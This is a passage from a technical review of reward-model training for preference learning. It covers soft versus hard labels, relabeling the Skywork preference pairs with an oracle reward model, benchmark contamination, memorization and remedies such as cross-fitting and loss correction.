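| Skywork pairs, teacher's soft labels | 77.0 | 79.3 |

On the new responses, the same teacher produces both the hard and the soft labels, and neither involves sampling. Soft labels added 1.3 points with GPT-4o and 0.7 with Qwen3-14B. These gains are much smaller than the roughly five points in the 2024 study, which suggests that most of that study's gain came from avoiding reversed labels. The comparison is rough because the two studies differ in their students, teachers and amounts of data.

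The way the student uses the grades may matter more. In the regression version, Zhou and colleagues trained the student to match the teacher's score difference by minimizing squared error. This nearly doubled the gain with GPT-4o and raised it from 0.7 to 3.9 points with Qwen3-14B. Squared error distinguishes a six-point lead from an eight-point lead, whereas the soft labels for both are close to 1 and barely differ. The complete RM-Distiller method scored higher, at 79.5 and 80.2, but it also rewrites responses and adds a language-modeling objective, so its full gain can't be credited to the labels.

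On the original Skywork pairs, soft labels from the two teachers raised RewardBench scores by 3.2 and 5.5 points. Each teacher agreed with the dataset on the winner of every pair it labeled, so this is direct evidence that a teacher's grades can add something to recorded choices. But the two teachers would have kept different pairs, and the table has only one original-label baseline, which can't match both selections exactly. Some of the gain may therefore come from dropping pairs on which the teacher and the dataset disagreed.

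Results on a second benchmark, RM-Bench, are less favorable. Compared with the original labels, GPT-4o's soft labels lowered the average score from about 63 to 62, and Qwen3-14B's raised it to about 64. On the hardest pairs, where the worse response has the more elaborate style, accuracy fell from 43.2% to 36.7% with GPT-4o's labels and 35.2% with Qwen3-14B's. The students may have learned the teachers' preference for polished formatting.

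### Grades from people

Afsharrad and colleagues used grades from human annotators, so their results don't depend on an oracle. They compared fixed soft labels with margins and scaling across 12 combinations of base model, training data and benchmark. Soft labels did worst of the three in eight combinations. With Mistral-7B trained on HelpSteer2, soft labels scored 0.694 on RewardBench, against 0.749 for margins and 0.800 for scaling. With Zephyr-7B trained on the same data, soft labels scored highest, at 0.807.

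These soft labels gave every "better" the same hand-picked probability, so they don't contradict the theorem, which requires the average to be correct. But the results show that turning a grade into a number between 0 and 1 is not enough to train a better model.

The same study has better evidence that the grades themselves are useful. With Llama-3.1-8B and HelpSteer2, a reward model trained with plain Bradley–Terry ranked 433 RewardBench pairs incorrectly. Learning the boundaries between grades reduced this to 282. The labels weren't sampled from an oracle, so reversed labels like those in the 2024 experiment can't explain the difference. Afsharrad and colleagues also report that the average score difference on incorrectly ranked pairs fell from 3.83 to 0.50. This drop is harder to interpret because the penalty that keeps the boundaries small also tends to keep the scores small.

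Lin and colleagues found much less benefit from soft labels, which barely changed accuracy. The hard labels in their baseline were not drawn at random. Their result and the small gains from GPT-4o and Qwen3-14B on new responses make it unlikely that graded labels alone regularly add five points.

### Teacher labels against the original labels

Replacing the original labels is a bigger step than adding grades to them. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, using six preference datasets about helpfulness or harmlessness. They trained a small teacher on half of each dataset's training pairs, used it to soft-label the other half, and trained an 8-billion-parameter student on that soft-labeled half. For comparison, they trained models of the same size on the original labels.

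Across 12 combinations of dataset and model family, students trained on the recorded labels were more accurate than those trained on the teacher's labels by an average of 1.0 percentage point on test pairs from the same dataset. The teacher's labels did better in five of the 12 cases, four of which involved harmlessness. They did worst with Qwen3-8B on HelpSteer3, where the student trained on them was about 6.5 points less accurate than the one trained on recorded labels, and also less accurate than its teacher.

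On other datasets in the same category, the students fell 6.4 points short of the best comparison models, but Le and colleagues attribute only 1.15 points of that to the teacher's labels. The rest remained when a student trained on recorded labels instead, so it reflects the difficulty of transferring between datasets. The teachers had only 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, and a strong oracle should make fewer errors, so the study is a demanding test of relabeling.

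Two studies from 2025 found that training on relabeled data worked better than training on the original data. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on all the human labels in HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an AI assistant, and TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit post summaries. The researchers then reversed every label that differed from the model's ranking, which was 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. On both datasets, DPO on the relabeled data produced a policy with a higher win rate against the starting model than DPO on the original data did.

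The experiment compared unsampled hard labels with the real ones, so it supplies what the 2024 study lacks. It suggests that the reversals corrected more labels than they spoiled. How strongly it suggests this depends on who judged the wins, since a judge with the same biases as the reward model would also favor a policy that learned from that model.

The other study, *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025), relabeled HH-RLHF with a system that chooses five safety rules to apply to each pair. It compared reward models trained on the new labels with ones trained on the human labels, using two random selections of data at each dataset size. The models trained on the new labels scored higher on RewardBench's safety tests at most sizes. Both the relabeling and the tests targeted safety, while many of the original annotators were judging helpfulness. The new labels may therefore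 be better for training a model to judge safety without being more accurate overall.

### Adding grades without replacing choices

A developer can use both an oracle and the original labels. Viano and colleagues compared DPO methods that use only recorded choices, methods that use only ratings, and three methods of their own that use both. Two of their methods, RDPO and ML-RDPO, had the highest average win rates across three language models on the benchmarks AlpacaEval and ArenaHard.

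They also give a theoretical reason why grades can reduce the amount of data needed. When one response is much better than the other, hard labels reveal little about how much better it is. The weaker response wins about 0.7% of the time if the true score difference is 5 and 0.25% if it is 6, so it would take many votes to tell a difference of 5 from a difference of 6. Accordingly, the known guarantee for DPO contains a factor of e^(4R), where R is the largest possible reward. This factor is nearly 3,000 when R = 2. The guarantees for RDPO and ML-RDPO avoid it if the score differences are accurate.

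Unlike the theorem about finer labels, this guarantee depends explicitly on the quality of the grades, measured by the average squared error between the oracle's score differences and the true ones. Some error is tolerable, but the benefit shrinks as the error grows. A developer who doesn't know the size of the error has to guess how much weight to give the grades.

Teachers can also give feedback on each token. *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied generative reward models, which write a critique before naming the better response. In ordinary training, the only feedback is whether the final verdict matches the label. Su and colleagues instead had specialist teachers for mathematics, code and safety assign a probability to every token the student wrote. This improved average performance over eight benchmarks by 4.60% to 5.55% in relative terms. But the method also trained the specialists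 separately, which avoids conflicts between subjects, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the more detailed feedback.

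## The argument for an oracle trained on the same data

Relabeled data are only as good as the oracle, so researchers have to justify their choice. Liu, Pan and colleagues gave two reasons for using Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2. Its developers had trained it only on the Skywork pairs, the same pairs the study relabeled, so it was unlikely to make out-of-distribution errors on them. It also led the RewardBench leaderboard.

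The facts behind these reasons are correct. The Skywork report by Liu, Zeng and colleagues describes training Gemma-2-27B-it, a general chat model, on the Skywork pairs for two passes. In October 2024 the model ranked first on RewardBench. The original version scored 93.8, and the retrained version that became the oracle scored 94.3. The problem is with the assumptions that connect these facts to the conclusion.

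### The hidden premises

Written out in full, the argument has two stated premises and three unstated ones:

1. The developers trained the oracle only on the pairs to be relabeled (stated).
2. Reward models make mistakes mainly on text unlike their training data (unstated).
3. The labels on the training pairs were right (unstated).
4. The oracle ranked first on RewardBench (stated).
5. A high rank shows that a model's scores are reliable, including the sizes of the gaps between them (unstated).

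Conclusion: on these pairs, the oracle's scores can stand in for a population's preferences.

Familiarity with the pairs isn't enough to make a reward model a good oracle, because a model that has learned wrong labels well will give wrong labels. The RewardBench leaderboard could provide an outside check, since its labels come from elsewhere, but only if the benchmark tests what relabeling requires.

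### Errors on familiar text

Errors of direction are plausibly more common on unfamiliar text, but errors of grade can be worse on familiar text. This is because each additional training pass over a hard-labeled pair pushes the predicted probability toward 0 or 1, whatever share of people would agree with the label. Liu, Pan and colleagues in effect rejected the oracle's own grades on its training data when they divided the score gaps by 20/3.

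An oracle trained on the same data does have one advantage. Suppose a dataset has one vote on each of 100 similar pairs, and 70 of the votes favor the more detailed response. A model that can't fit each pair separately will learn a probability of about 0.70 for all of them, which is a better label than any one vote. But this only works if the labels are votes from people who sometimes disagree, and most of the Skywork labels are not such votes.

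### Where the training labels came from

The oracle's developers used version 0.2 of the Skywork data, which leaves out 4,957 pairs from the first release, according to the dataset's card in 五号数据雷达's *Skywork 发布 Skywork/Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K-v0.2 数据集, 应用在 奖励模型、偏好对 领域* (2024), a post on a Chinese data site. All the removed pairs came from Magpie Ultra, one of the sets that the reward model ArmoRM had labeled, so ArmoRM's share of the labels fell only from 73% to 71%.

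| Source | Pairs in version 0.2 | Share | What decided the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four sets) | 54,582 | 71% | ArmoRM's scores |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 11% | GPT-4's judgment |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 9% | Human ratings of helpfulness |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 9% | A rule about when to refuse |

ArmoRM's scores alone determined the winner of each Magpie pair, so the labels don't record any disagreement. A model that learned them perfectly would give probabilities close to 1, and those would accurately predict ArmoRM's choices. So the clustering near 1 that Liu, Pan and colleagues found unrealistic may partly be good calibration to a labeler that always gives the same answer. Dividing by 20/3 then turned predictions of ArmoRM's choices into guesses about how much people disagree.

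The developers suspected that ArmoRM was biased toward text from a small model, so they lowered the scores in two of the sets by fixed amounts. This could not correct any labels, because both responses in a Magpie pair come from the same model, and subtracting a constant from both scores changes neither the winner nor the gap.

The adjustment changed which pairs were selected. Liu, Zeng and colleagues ranked pairs by the average of their two scores and kept the top 30% of math pairs, the top 30% of coding pairs and the top 10% of everything else. After the subtraction, only 42 of about 98,000 pairs from the small model made it into the dataset. The other ArmoRM-labeled pairs in it all contain text from models with at least 70 billion parameters, the kind of text on which the developers suspected ArmoRM was unreliable.

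That doesn't prove the labels are wrong. If ArmoRM scores all text from large models too low by the same amount, it can still rank two such responses correctly. The bias is also uncertain, because each model generates its own prompts in the Magpie method, and the small model may have scored high because its questions were easier. Pairing the best and worst of five responses should also produce fewer reversed labels than pairing two at random.

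The WildGuardMix labels have a different problem, because the developers filtered these pairs with an earlier version of the oracle. The pairs contain adversarial prompts, written to trick a model into giving harmful help or refusing a harmless request. When the developers trained on all of them, the model lost more in general ability than it gained in safety, so they kept only the pairs that the earlier version already ranked correctly. According to the dataset card in 五号数据雷达, that version was the 27-billion-parameter one. The oracle's agreement with the remaining labels is therefore partly a result of this selection.

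*Skywork-Reward-V2*, the same Skywork team's 2025 follow-up, notes that ArmoRM was itself trained on Preference 700K, a combination of eight datasets. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced more than half of the annotations in Preference 700K. A preference can therefore pass from a GPT model to ArmoRM, then to the oracle, then to a student, without a person checking it at any step.

The best evidence that the Skywork labels contain errors also comes from the 2025 follow-up, which used version 0.2 as its starting data. Human annotators and language models rechecked the pairs, and the team trained reward models on three versions of the data. The original labels gave an average benchmark score of 70.0. Keeping only the pairs whose labels passed the check raised the score to 71.0, and adding back the failed pairs with their labels reversed raised it to 73.0. If most of the failed labels had been right, reversing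 them should have made the model worse. But benchmark scores are an indirect test of the labels, and the gain isn't enough to tell how many were wrong.

A large oracle may average out the random errors of the smaller model that labeled its training data. The oracle does score higher than ArmoRM on RewardBench, by 94.3 to 90.8 overall and by 89.9 to 76.8 on the difficult chat pairs. But if ArmoRM consistently prefers a certain style, the oracle can learn that preference as easily as any other pattern in the labels. Because the oracle was trained on these labels, it is likely to agree with them, including their systematic errors.

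### What a leaderboard rank measures

RewardBench measures only accuracy, on 2,985 test items. The oracle would score 94.3 at any temperature, so its rank is not evidence for the quality of the grades, which were needed for the study.

A reward model's leaderboard rank is also a weak guide to whether it will prefer the right response on other data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compared 31 open reward models and found that a rise from about 80 to above 90 on RewardBench did not reliably come with better results on newer benchmarks. QRM-Gemma-2-27B scored 94.4 on RewardBench, almost the same as the oracle's score, but averaged 65.0 over seven benchmarks against the oracle's 71.2. Of the top 20 models on the leaderboard, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data, so agreement among them is not independent confirmation.

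Liu, Zeng and colleagues, who developed the oracle, reached a score of 96.3 with a 27-billion-parameter model by filtering their data further, but they did not release the model at the time. They wanted to test it more and could not tell whether the high score reflected better judgment or overfitting to the benchmark.

### Prompts shared with the benchmark

Version 0.2 leaves out 4,957 pairs because RewardBench's maintainers discovered that several top models had trained on prompts that also appear in the benchmark. One maintainer, posting as natolambert, reported this on GitHub in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*. One shared prompt begins with a proposal for a kind of "20 Questions" about the user's personality.

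The maintainers searched for runs of seven or more words that occurred in both sets of prompts. They found matches for 673 RewardBench items, more than a fifth of the benchmark, and 530 of these were math or coding items. The likely source is Llama 3.1 405B, which wrote the prompts in Magpie Ultra. In the Magpie method, a model receives an empty chat template and fills in a user's question. natolambert suspected that Meta had trained Llama on some of these prompts. The leaderboard now flags reward models known to have trained on the affected dataset.

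These matches mattered little for the oracle's rank. The search compared only prompts, so a match doesn't mean that the reward model had seen the benchmark's responses or labels. When the developers retrained on version 0.2, the 27-billion-parameter model's score rose by 0.5 points and the 8-billion-parameter model's by 0.6. Removing the remaining matches as well made almost no difference. Leaked answers would normally raise a score, so removing them should have lowered the scores.

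Liu, Zeng and colleagues suggested instead that many of the removed pairs conflicted with RewardBench's preferences. They found no obvious difference between the prompts in those pairs and the rest, and left the question open. ArmoRM had labeled every removed pair, so some of its labels may have been wrong, or its standards may differ from the benchmark's.

Version 0.2 is less contaminated, but 445 of its pairs still have prompts that match the benchmark. They match 460 RewardBench items, or 15% of the total. The developers considered these matches probably harmless, but they make RewardBench a less strict out-of-distribution test for students trained on the same pairs.

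### One benchmark in two roles

Liu, Pan and colleagues used RewardBench both to justify their choice of oracle and to test the students trained on the oracle's labels. An oracle with a top score on a benchmark is likely to produce students that do well on it, so the students' absolute scores are weak evidence of how they would do elsewhere.

The comparison between kinds of label is safer, because all the students learned from the same oracle. But the size of the difference still depends on the choice of test. Suppose the oracle is right on a share a of the test pairs, and a student agrees with the oracle on a share q of them, equally often whether the oracle is right or wrong. Then

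student's accuracy = a · q + (1 − a) · (1 − q).

If finer labels raise q by some amount, accuracy rises by 2a − 1 times that amount. With a = 0.943, as on RewardBench, a five-point gain in accuracy requires about 5.6 points more agreement with the oracle. On PPE Preference, a benchmark of human votes where the oracle is right 63.6% of the time, the same 5.6 points would add only about 1.5 points of accuracy. This is a rough guide because it assumes that students follow the oracle equally closely when it is right and when it is wrong, which real students won't do. Still, copying the oracle faithfully can look more valuable on a benchmark where the oracle excels than it would be on human votes.

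### When a fixed and plausible oracle is enough

The 2024 study has a good defense even if its oracle is inaccurate. It was designed to compare label scales, which requires only a fixed and plausible oracle. The theorem about finer labels holds for any set of preference probabilities, whether or not they describe real people. If the experiment treats the oracle's probabilities as the truth, the oracle can't mislabel anything. ArmoRM's mistakes then affect all four kinds of label equally, so they can't explain why one kind does better.

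Keeping the simulated preferences fixed is easy, but making them plausible is harder because the benefit of finer labels depends on how close the preferences are to even. The variance of a randomly drawn hard label is z(1 − z), which is 0.23 for z = 0.646 but only 0.05 for z = 0.95. If people agree more strongly than the chosen temperature implies, single votes are less noisy, so finer labels have less noise to remove. The experiment can then show the correct direction of the effect but the wrong size, as can other simulations of human labelers.

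The defense also fits the study's test on new pairs better than it fits RewardBench. If the oracle defines the truth, the natural test is whether students recover its preferences on new pairs. But RewardBench has its own labels, so the oracle's accuracy matters again there, and the study's largest gains were on RewardBench.

This defense makes the original justification unnecessary, because if any fixed and plausible scorer will do, the oracle doesn't need to be trained on the same pairs. An oracle trained on them is in fact a poor choice, since training may have inflated its score gaps on the pairs it has to grade. The defense also doesn't help a developer who wants to replace the labels in a dataset and train a product on the result, because that developer needs labels that match what people prefer.

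### Other kinds of oracle

The obvious alternative is a larger or more general scorer, which has seen more kinds of text and may not have learned the labels it is meant to improve. But some larger scorers have been trained on the same data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* lists INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, which is more than twice as large as the oracle and scores 95.1 on RewardBench, among the models trained on Skywork's data. Relabeling the Skywork pairs with it could reproduce many of the same errors.

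A general language model acting as a judge, such as GPT-4o, avoids that problem. GPT-4o scores 86.7 on RewardBench, well below the oracle, but it matches the human votes in PPE Preference more often, at 67.7% against 63.6%. Choosing an oracle by its leaderboard score can therefore be misleading.

A general judge may apply its own standard. In the 2025 follow-up, language models without human examples agreed with human-verified labels on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones. When the team retrieved similar pairs with human labels and put them in the prompt, agreement rose to 93% and 84%. People without language-model tools reached 81% and 76%. The reference labels came from annotators who were allowed such tools, which may favor the assisted methods. Still, the low agreement on subjective pairs is a reason to avoid using a judge without human examples where tastes differ.

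Automatic relabeling of the Skywork pairs themselves brought no clear benefit either. The same team repeated its check without human guidance, using only language models and a reward model. Dropping the pairs that failed gave a score of 71.0, the same as with human guidance. Reversing their labels gave 70.5, compared with 73.0 with human guidance. The half-point difference between dropping and reversing may be chance, but the large gain from reversing labels had disappeared.

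A scorer trained on separate data has never seen the labels in question, so its agreement with them is real evidence that they are correct. But it also has a greater risk of out-of-distribution errors. *Skywork-Reward-V2* measured this by letting several scorers keep or reverse the existing labels of pairs from a large public pool, then asking people whether they agreed.

| Scorer | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with reversed labels |
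|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 57% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 72% | 61% |
| Both Skywork models together | 71% | 60% |
| Model trained only on human-verified pairs | 84% | 88% |

The 27-billion-parameter Skywork model is from the same series as the 2024 oracle. Of every 100 labels it reversed, it corrected about 61 and made about 39 wrong. Adding the smaller Skywork model didn't help, which is expected because the two models learned from the same pairs and probably share many errors.

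The model trained on human-verified pairs did far better. Some of that advantage probably comes from better labels, but its training pairs were also more like the test pairs, which may have helped. The comparison doesn't separate the two effects. It does suggest that the most useful thing to know about an oracle is who checked its training labels, which you can't tell from its size or leaderboard rank.

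Seemingly separate training data can also be connected to the dataset being relabeled or to its labels. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models are much stronger than the 2024 oracle, but their developers began with version 0.2 of the same dataset. FsfairX, the reward model that Djuhera and colleagues used to check preference datasets, learned from Preference 700K rather than the Skywork pairs. But ArmoRM, which produced the Magpie labels, is an extension of FsfairX. If FsfairX agreed with those labels, that might only show that two related models have similar preferences.

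A compromise is to train a scorer on half of the Skywork pairs and use it to label the other half. The text would resemble the scorer's training data, but the scorer would not have seen the labels it was replacing. This would make its score gaps more trustworthy, though the labels would be no more human, because about 71% of the scorer's training labels would still come from ArmoRM.

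## What happens when the oracle has memorized its labels

An oracle that scores its own training pairs was fitted to the labels it is supposed to improve. If it fit them closely, the new labels contain the same noise as the recorded ones, and relabeling achieves little. The severity of this problem depends on how long the oracle was trained and what kind of noise the recorded labels contain.

### What a memorized label teaches

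If 70% of people prefer the first response in each of 100 similar pairs, and each pair has one recorded vote, about 70 of the votes will be 1 and 30 will be 0. An oracle that fits every vote exactly returns the same ones and zeros, so its "soft" labels add nothing to the votes. An oracle that never trained on these pairs, but learned from many others like them, can return about 0.7 for all 100.

Both sets of labels average 0.7, so a student that can't tell the pairs apart learns the same score difference from either set, log(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85. The choice of labels matters when similar pairs are scarce. With only five such pairs, most of the votes favor the less popular response 16% of the time, and with a single pair, the vote does so 30% of the time. A student flexible enough to fit single pairs has a further problem, because training on a label of 1 keeps increasing the score difference,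 while training on a label of 0.7 stops increasing it at 0.85.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 study that a teacher that fits all its labels just returns them. Under their distillation theorem, a teacher's soft labels never have a higher Rademacher complexity than the original labels, provided the soft labels are correct on average. Memorized votes meet that condition because each vote is a fair draw from the population, but they don't reduce the complexity at all.

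Applying a temperature doesn't fix memorized labels. Suppose the oracle returns 0.99 for the pairs with a vote of 1 and 0.01 for the rest. Dividing the score differences by 20/3, as in the 2024 study, changes these labels to 0.67 and 0.33. They now look like moderate preferences, but their average over the 100 pairs is 0.57 instead of 0.70, so they no longer satisfy the unbiasedness assumption.

A pair on which 95% of people prefer the first response would also get a label of 0.67 if its one vote went that way and the oracle fitted it equally well. The temperature reduces the oracle's confidence on both kinds of pair, but it can't restore the information about which kind people dispute. Real oracles seldom fit their data this perfectly, and any remaining differences between score gaps may still carry some of that information.

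### Why single votes are easy to memorize

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) traces overconfident reward models to comparisons that occur only once or a few times. In its example, three responses have true scores of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once.

The thousand votes give a good estimate of the first score difference, but the single vote can't give a good estimate of the second. Whichever response wins that vote, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows, so training to completion drives the gap toward infinity. The third response wins the comparison with probability 0.27. If it wins, a policy trained to maximize the scores would choose it over the better response.

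In this example every response has its own freely adjustable score. A language model uses the same parameters for all texts, which limits how closely it can fit any one vote. But Zhu and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI that a reward model's test loss can get worse after a single pass through the training data. The Skywork developers trained their oracle for two passes.

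*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports a related effect in which the training loss on pairs with the strongest preferences quickly fell to almost zero. It concludes that the model was learning surface patterns. Soft labels kept the loss from reaching zero and significantly improved performance.

Zhu and colleagues also use soft labels, but they create them while the reward model is still training. In each pass, they update the model on the data and then use the model to replace hard labels with soft ones. Their analysis of the simplified setting shows that this method learns the true preferences for frequently compared responses and largely ignores rare comparisons. They report better results than standard training in simulations and with neural networks. The model relabels the same data it is trained on, but does so before it has fully fitted the votes.

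### Two sources of error in the student

Dao, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference*, worked out what a teacher's flaws cost the student. They treat the true probabilities as an unknown that the teacher estimates, and compare the actual student with the best student that someone could train from the true probabilities. For a student trained on the same data as its teacher, their main result has this form:

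(student's error)² ≤ C · [δ² + (teacher's error)²].

The teacher's error is the typical distance between its probabilities and the true ones, weighted by how much such a mistake affects the student's loss. The constant C depends on the loss and the data. The term δ is a complexity measure closely related to Rademacher complexity.

When the teacher and student share their data, δ depends on the complexity of both. The training labels determined the teacher, so the bound must cover every teacher that other labels might have produced. For one standard family of models, δ² is proportional to the model's dimension times log(n) / n, where n is the number of examples. If the teacher has 100 times the student's dimension, δ² is about 100 times as large as it would be if it depended only on the student.

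The formula allows for two kinds of failure. A teacher that is too simple or has trained too little gives inaccurate probabilities, and the student learns them. A very flexible teacher can give accurate probabilities on new examples but poor ones on its own training examples, which are the only examples the student is trained on.

Dao and colleagues constructed a worst case for each. In the underfitting case, the teacher ignores its input and predicts the average label, shrunk toward zero by a penalty. With 10,000 examples and a penalty of 0.1, it would turn a true probability of 0.70 into about 0.64. The penalty falls as the number of examples, n, grows, but at the rate they chose, the student's squared error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, although 1/n is achievable.

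In the overfitting case, the teacher returns the recorded label for any example in its training set and a weighted average of nearby labels for anything else. Its predictions on new examples approach the truth as the dataset grows. But a student that learns a single constant from the training-set predictions still has a sizable error, however large the dataset.

This second result depends on the student's loss. The student in the example minimizes squared error on log-probabilities, and the logarithm exaggerates confident labels. The same happens if a student learns an oracle's score differences by regression, as in one version of RM-Distiller. For the 100 pairs above, labels of 0.99 and 0.01 correspond to score differences of 4.6 and −4.6. These average 1.84, so the student would predict that 86% of people prefer the first response, not 70%. Cross-entropy, which Liu and colleagues used,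 would give the correct 70% from memorized votes if the student could only learn one value for all the pairs, so the worst case doesn't directly apply to their experiment.

Another theorem in the same paper is more relevant to relabeling. It shows that a student does well if the teacher's probabilities are accurate on the training examples and the student's model class is not too complex. The bound does not depend on the teacher's complexity. A benchmark measures an oracle's accuracy on new text, so it is the wrong check when the oracle labels its own training pairs.

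### Cross-fitting a preference dataset

Dao and colleagues' remedy for overfitting is cross-fitting, which has long been in use in statistics. The previous section's compromise, an oracle trained on half of the pairs that labels the other half, leaves the first half without new labels. Cross-fitting rotates the roles so that every pair gets a label from an oracle that never trained on it. For preference data, the procedure would be:

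1. Split the pairs into B equal parts, called folds. Keep pairs with the same or nearly the same prompt in one fold, so that an oracle can't learn a pair's label from its near-duplicate.
2. For each fold, train a new oracle on all the other folds. Start from a general language model each time, because a released reward model may already have trained on every pair.
3. Have each oracle score the fold that it did not train on, and convert the score differences into labels.
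4. Combine the folds and train one student on all of them.

The third step needs care because two oracles can rank every pair the same way but produce score gaps of different sizes. A separate temperature for each fold would correct this. Cross-fitting also makes these temperatures easier to choose, because each fold's oracle was not trained on that fold's recorded votes, which can therefore serve as calibration data. However, ArmoRM produced most of the recorded labels for the Skywork pairs, so temperatures fitted to them would mainly match ArmoRM's choices.

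Training takes the most compute. With ten folds, the number Dao and colleagues used, each oracle would train on about 69,000 of the 77,016 Skywork pairs, and the ten runs together would take nine times as much compute as training one oracle on all the pairs. Two folds take no more compute than a single full run, but each oracle then trains on only half the data. Scoring takes the same compute in every case, because each pair needs a score from only one oracle.

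The reported gains were measured on tabular and image data. On the FICO credit dataset, Dao and colleagues used a random forest of 500 decision trees as the teacher and forests of 1 to 40 trees as students. Cross-fitting raised the students' AUC (called AUROC earlier) by up to 4 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, they made the teachers overfit by not randomly flipping and cropping the training images. Cross-fitting and loss correction together raised accuracy by up to 1.5%.

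Cross-fitting helped most with the deepest teachers on CIFAR-10, and its effect was clearer in the students' test loss than in their accuracy, as expected if memorization mostly distorts confidence. A test of cross-fitting for relabeling should therefore measure how well the student's probabilities match people's votes, as well as how often the student picks the preferred response.

An oracle that hasn't memorized its labels can still give worse labels than the recorded ones. In the experiment by Le and colleagues, no teacher scored a pair it had trained on, yet students trained on the recorded labels were slightly more accurate on average than those trained on the teachers' labels. The cause may be weak teachers, which cross-fitting can't improve.

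### Correcting a teacher that has learned too little

For underfitting, Dao and colleagues use loss correction, which brings the recorded label back into the student's training. With squared error on log-probabilities, the student's target changes from log(p̂) to

log(p̂) + γ · (y − p̂),

where p̂ is the teacher's probability, y is the recorded label and γ sets the size of the correction. The full correction has γ = 1/p̂.

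Suppose a teacher gives 0.5 for a group of pairs whose true share is 0.7. With the full correction, the target is 0.31 for a vote of 1 and −1.69 for a vote of 0. Over many votes the targets average −0.29, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.75, much closer to the true 0.7 than the teacher's 0.5.

The drawback of the full correction is that it can add a lot of noise. If the teacher's probability is 0.01 and the vote is 1, it adds 99 to the target. Dao and colleagues therefore choose a smaller γ that balances the teacher's bias against this noise. In their image experiments, intermediate values worked best, and test accuracy dropped sharply when the correction became too strong. On Adult, a table of census data, they made the teacher underfit by limiting the depth of its trees. Loss correction consistently helped there, and with the shallowest teachers the student did better than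 its teacher.

Loss correction can't help with memorized labels, because y − p̂ is zero when the teacher returns the recorded label. Cross-fitting therefore has to come first. The correction also assumes that the recorded labels are right on average. On the Magpie pairs, it would pull the student toward ArmoRM's labels, whether or not people agree with them.

### Did the 2024 oracle memorize its pairs?

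The oracle's unscaled probabilities clustered near 1. Memorization would explain this, but so would a predictable labeler such as ArmoRM, or pairing the best of five responses with the worst.

Liu and colleagues also plot the oracle's labels for the "chosen" response in every pair, and none falls below 0.5. If "chosen" means the response that the dataset marks as better, the oracle reproduced the recorded winner in all of the roughly 77,000 pairs, which would be strong evidence of memorization. If it means the response that the oracle itself scored higher, no label could fall below 0.5, and the plot is not evidence of memorization. The caption attributes the pattern to the ordering of the responses, which fits the second reading better but doesn't rule out the first.

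The students trained on continuous labels had only one or two billion parameters, yet they picked the right response in about 94% of held-out pairs from the same collection. A model with 27 billion parameters could probably do at least as well without having trained on the pairs, so memorization may have decided the winner in only a few percent of them. It could still have inflated the score gaps on all of them.

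The test by Zhang and colleagues provides some evidence of inflated gaps. The same oracle was less confident on MultiPref, even on pairs that annotators agreed about. This is consistent with the oracle having memorized the Skywork pairs, but MultiPref's pairs may simply be closer in quality.

A better test would use new pairs built the same way. Researchers could have the same language models answer new prompts, use ArmoRM to choose the best and worst of five responses, and compare the oracle's score gaps on these pairs with its gaps on the Magpie pairs it trained on. Much larger gaps on the training pairs would suggest memorization, and similar gaps would be evidence against it.

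### When a same-data teacher can help

A model doesn't always reproduce the noise in its labels. In the 2024 experiment, about a quarter of the randomly drawn hard labels reversed the oracle's ranking. The students trained on these labels still picked the right response in 93.3% (Llama) and 93.7% (Gemma) of held-out pairs. If those students had relabeled their own training data, they would probably have corrected many of the reversals.

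*Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (Das, Dhillon and colleagues, 2024) studies a procedure that trains a classifier on noisy labels, replaces those labels with the classifier's own predictions and trains again. In an illustration with two well-separated classes, retraining raised test accuracy from 89% to 97.67%. Retraining did not improve accuracy when the classes were close together and the amount of noise was the same.

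The proof covers a simple linear classifier whose training labels were flipped independently at random. Retraining the classifier on its own predictions helps if the flip rate p is close enough to one half and the number of examples is roughly between d / (1 − 2p)² and d² / (1 − 2p)², where d is the number of features. With too few examples, the first classifier's predictions are no better than the noisy labels. Large language models have far more parameters than a preference dataset has pairs, so the proof doesn't apply to them.

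The experiments used neural networks, which the proof doesn't cover either. Das and colleagues added noise to image labels, as one might to protect privacy. In the noisiest CIFAR-10 setting, only 33% of the given labels were correct, but the first model predicted the correct label for 59% of the same training images. Retraining on all of these predictions raised test accuracy from 57.8% to 60.1%. Retraining only on images where the prediction matched the given label raised it to 63.8%, although this kept just 31% of the data.

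For preference pairs, the equivalent filter would keep only those where the oracle agrees with the recorded choice. An oracle that has memorized every label agrees with all of them, so the filter would remove nothing.

To guard against memorization in these experiments, Das and colleagues used 5,000 correctly labeled images to decide when to stop training. They also tried a larger network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. At one noise level, its accuracy before retraining was 37.5%, compared with 44.5% for the smaller network, which they attribute to more overfitting. Overfitting reduced the benefit of retraining on all predictions but didn't eliminate it, as accuracy still rose by 1.8 points for the larger network, compared with 2.5 for the smaller one.

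*Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise* (Das and Sanghavi, 2023) explains how soft labels can help in the same situation. In self-distillation, the student has the same architecture as its teacher and learns from the teacher's probabilities on the same data. The teacher in this paper is a linear model with a penalty on large weights, which keeps it from fitting every label.

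A student that learns only from this teacher's predictions is less sensitive to label noise than the teacher but more biased. In parts of the data where the penalty and the data have equal influence, label noise adds a quarter as much variance to the student's estimates as to the teacher's, but the student's squared bias is 2.25 times as large. The trade is worthwhile if the labels are noisy enough. Without the penalty, the student reproduces the teacher, which is the linear version of memorization, and does not improve on it.

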